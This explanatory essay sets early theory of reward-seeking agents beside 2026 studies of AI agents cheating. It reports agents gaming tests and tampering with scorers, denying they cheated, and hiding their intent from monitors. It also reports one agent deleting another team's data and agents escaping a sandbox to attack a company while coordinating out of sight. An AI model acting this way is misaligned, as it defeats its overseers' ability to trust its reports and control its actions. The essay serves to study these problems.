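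The main result they cite is by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, who studied in 2011 what such agents would do if they could control their own inputs. In experiments in the 1950s, rats that could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuits in their brains kept pressing it and neglected to eat. Ring and Orseau showed that several kinds of artificial agent would behave similarly. The reasoning is simple when the agent cares only about reward. Suppose it earns 0.6 points a step by doing its task, or can spend *k* steps taking over the reward signal and then give itself 1 point a step. Over 100 steps:

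Do the task: 100 × 0.6 = 60 points

Take over the signal: (100 − *k*) × 1 points

Taking over the signal is better for the agent whenever it takes fewer than 40 steps. If the agent plans 1,000 steps ahead, the limit rises to 400, so an agent that plans further ahead has more reason to cheat. However, the agent must first work out that the signal can be taken over. Some agents in the 2011 analysis resisted. One of them did so because it sought knowledge instead of reward, and faked observations would teach it nothing about the world.

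Daniel Dewey reached a related result the same year. He showed that AIXI-like agents will in general find and alter whatever part of the world produces their rewards. An agent that depends on people for its rewards would try to replace them with something more reliable. Dewey proposed value learners as a remedy. These agents start out uncertain about what people want and treat what they observe as evidence about it. Hibbard's 2012 remedy was to define the agent's goal in terms of its internal model of the world rather than the signals it receives.

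### Cheating by real agents

AI systems commonly get good scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, which researchers now call reward hacking. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five of the leading models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gives models opportunities to take shortcuts such as skipping a verification step, inferring the answer from data stored near the task, and tampering with the functions that evaluate the work.

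The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the highest rate as 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Small differences in the ranking mean little. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

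Only some of this cheating resembles what Ring, Orseau and Dewey described. Gray Swan counts tampering with the scorer as cheating, but also reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free space in a shared store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, but it did not interfere with the source of its reward.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the most detailed experiments, 17 in all, with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests was faulty, and no correct program could pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test or report that the test was faulty. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, although its instructions forbade this.

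When agents built on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents using that model in teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. When the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. An AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats did not stop the spread, since 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats then cheated themselves.

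Vaid offers two explanations. The acceptance may act as permission, and the cheat may show the agent a method that works when every honest method fails. There is good evidence for both. Among lone agents that saw no example of cheating, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. But permission does not explain why so many agents copied cheats marked as rejected. Vaid also looked for a representation of permission inside a small open model. On a scale where 1 means the agents were told cheating was allowed, those that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, and those that saw the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments with labels.

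Most of the teams started with a cheat that Vaid had planted, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. The results therefore show how cheating can spread but do not measure how often it starts in ordinary work. Cheating also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

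### How far the mechanisms match

The 2011 papers and the 2026 tests both indicate that a system which improves by raising a score may raise the score without doing the work. NIST, the US standards agency, explains that in reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, developers must design the tasks carefully or the model will learn unintended ways to earn the reward. This is close to the theorists' argument, except that cheating can arise without a plan. Training strengthens whatever behavior happens to earn reward, even if the model's reasoning never involved the reward.

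After training, the match is worse:

| | AIXI-like agents | Agents in the 2026 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward while working | Yes, and they plan to get more of it | None in Vaid's experiments, where the models were fixed |
| When they cheat | Whenever they expect it to bring more reward | In 0.8% to 62.8% of Gray Swan's runs, depending on the model |
| What changes the rate | The expected reward, and how far ahead they plan | Training, apparent permission, examples and warnings |
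| Proposed or tested remedy | A different kind of goal | A warning from an honest agent, which helps but often fails |

The effect of the warnings is especially hard to explain by reward-seeking alone. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when a teammate had cheated and nobody objected. After one message that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and after two messages, 2 did. The messages did not change which code would pass, so an agent that cared only about passing would have ignored them unless it took them as a sign that somebody might punish cheating.

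MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) gives better evidence of deliberate cheating. It reports that agents reason explicitly about fooling the program that grades them, sometimes while mentioning the instruction not to. It also quotes Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale, often one that presents the exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

An incident in July 2026 came closest to Dewey's prediction that agents would find and alter the source of their rewards. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to have no contact with each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.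 They were at least looking for the source of their rewards, although they were not AIXI-like and nobody had programmed them to maximise a reward over the rest of their existence.

So the early analysis was right about the problem, but its remedies fit modern systems poorly. Hibbard's remedy requires engineers to define a goal in terms of the agent's model of the world, and nobody knows how to write such a definition for a language model. Dewey's remedy is closer to current practice, since companies train models on human judgments. But Dewey's value learner would treat a high rating as evidence about what people want, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to increase the rating itself, which brings back the problem Dewey wanted to avoid.

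It is also hard to know how much difference the 2011 papers made. Engineers who train capable agents by reinforcement learning eventually run into reward hacking, whether or not they have read any theory. The papers were of some use because they gave engineers a general reason to expect reward hacking to continue as systems improve, but engineers could not have used them to predict whether a particular model would cheat in 1% of runs or 60%.

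### What the early writers missed

Good predicted the design of advanced AI better than its timing. He correctly expected an enormous neural network that would run in parallel and be very good with language. In 1962 he described what machines might be like if their intelligence had a low ceiling. They would have an immense memory but modest intelligence, translate languages, and quickly write music and poetry that seemed uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. Good thought there was probably no such ceiling, but his description fits the first popular chatbots, released sixty years later, fairly well.

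Good was wrong about how the machine would learn. He pictured an instructor teaching a pupil through demonstrations, rewards and conversation. Engineers instead trained networks to predict huge amounts of text that people had already written, and added the rewards afterwards. The theorists of 2011 didn't foresee this either. An AIXI-like agent starts with no knowledge of people and learns only what helps it get reward. Yudkowsky and colleagues similarly expected the danger to come from a machine's indifference to people rather than malice.

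A model trained on human text learns what cheating is, and that people disapprove of it, before it starts work. It can explain a rule and then break it. It also reproduces some human social behaviour, which the mathematics of a single agent and its environment leaves out. Vaid had predicted from research on human conformity that group approval would spread cheating. A psychologist who knew nothing about AIXI might have predicted this better than the theorists. The experiments confirmed the prediction: in networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

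Another consequence is that cheating can depend on context in ways that would be surprising in an agent with a fixed goal. In one experiment, agents moved on to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When fresh agents took over with just the first agents' written notes, the rate was only 39%. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

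The early writers also did not foresee an advantage of training on text. Many models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before acting, so people or other programs can read it. But this written reasoning can be misleading. Vaid cites experiments in which developers penalised models whenever a monitor detected an intention to cheat in their reasoning. Under strong optimisation, the models kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid it.

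### Self-improvement and machines far beyond people

Good's intelligence explosion is still a prediction, but companies now treat self-improvement as a danger to assess before they release a model. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of OpenAI's safety document for those models, includes self-improvement in its headings alongside biological and cyber threats.

An explosion might first show up in pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts. If the model gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its loss on that word is 2 bits. If the probability is one in two, the loss is 1 bit.

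To see what progress without an explosion might look like, suppose that each tenfold increase in computing removes 10% of the loss that training can still remove. Starting from 1 bit:

First tenfold increase: 1.00 → 0.90, a fall of 0.10

Second: 0.90 → 0.81, a fall of 0.09

Third: 0.81 → 0.729, a fall of 0.081

If computing grew at a steady rate, the fall would be smaller each year. A much faster fall would require far more computing, better training methods, or both.

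An intelligence explosion could produce a faster fall, but so could a company spending much more on computing or its staff having several good ideas. A faster fall would support Good's prediction only if AI systems made the improvements and the improved systems then made further improvements more quickly.

Loss is also an awkward measure of an intelligence explosion. No model can predict text perfectly, because writers make arbitrary choices, so loss must eventually level off even if the model's other abilities keep growing. A small improvement in prediction may also do little to help a model design better models. The direct test would be to hold computing power and human staff constant and check whether each generation of AI systems doing the research makes a bigger improvement to the next one than the previous generation made to it. Nobody outside the companies can run this test, so governments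 that want an early warning would have to ask the companies for the results.

There is less direct evidence for intelligence far beyond the human level. Machines play Go better than any person and have proved theorems that mathematicians had not, which shows that human ability is not the limit in those fields. Success in both is clearly defined, so it is easy to practice and to check results. Whether a machine could be as far ahead of people in diplomacy or in running a company is still mostly a matter of argument, and the argument has changed little since Chalmers made it in 2010.

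Reward hacking complicates the evidence on both questions. When agents do machine learning research, they can often edit the program that scores their work, so an agent could appear to have improved a model when it had only changed the score. Anyone measuring self-improvement has to keep the scoring program out of the agents' reach and repeat the measurement on a clean copy.
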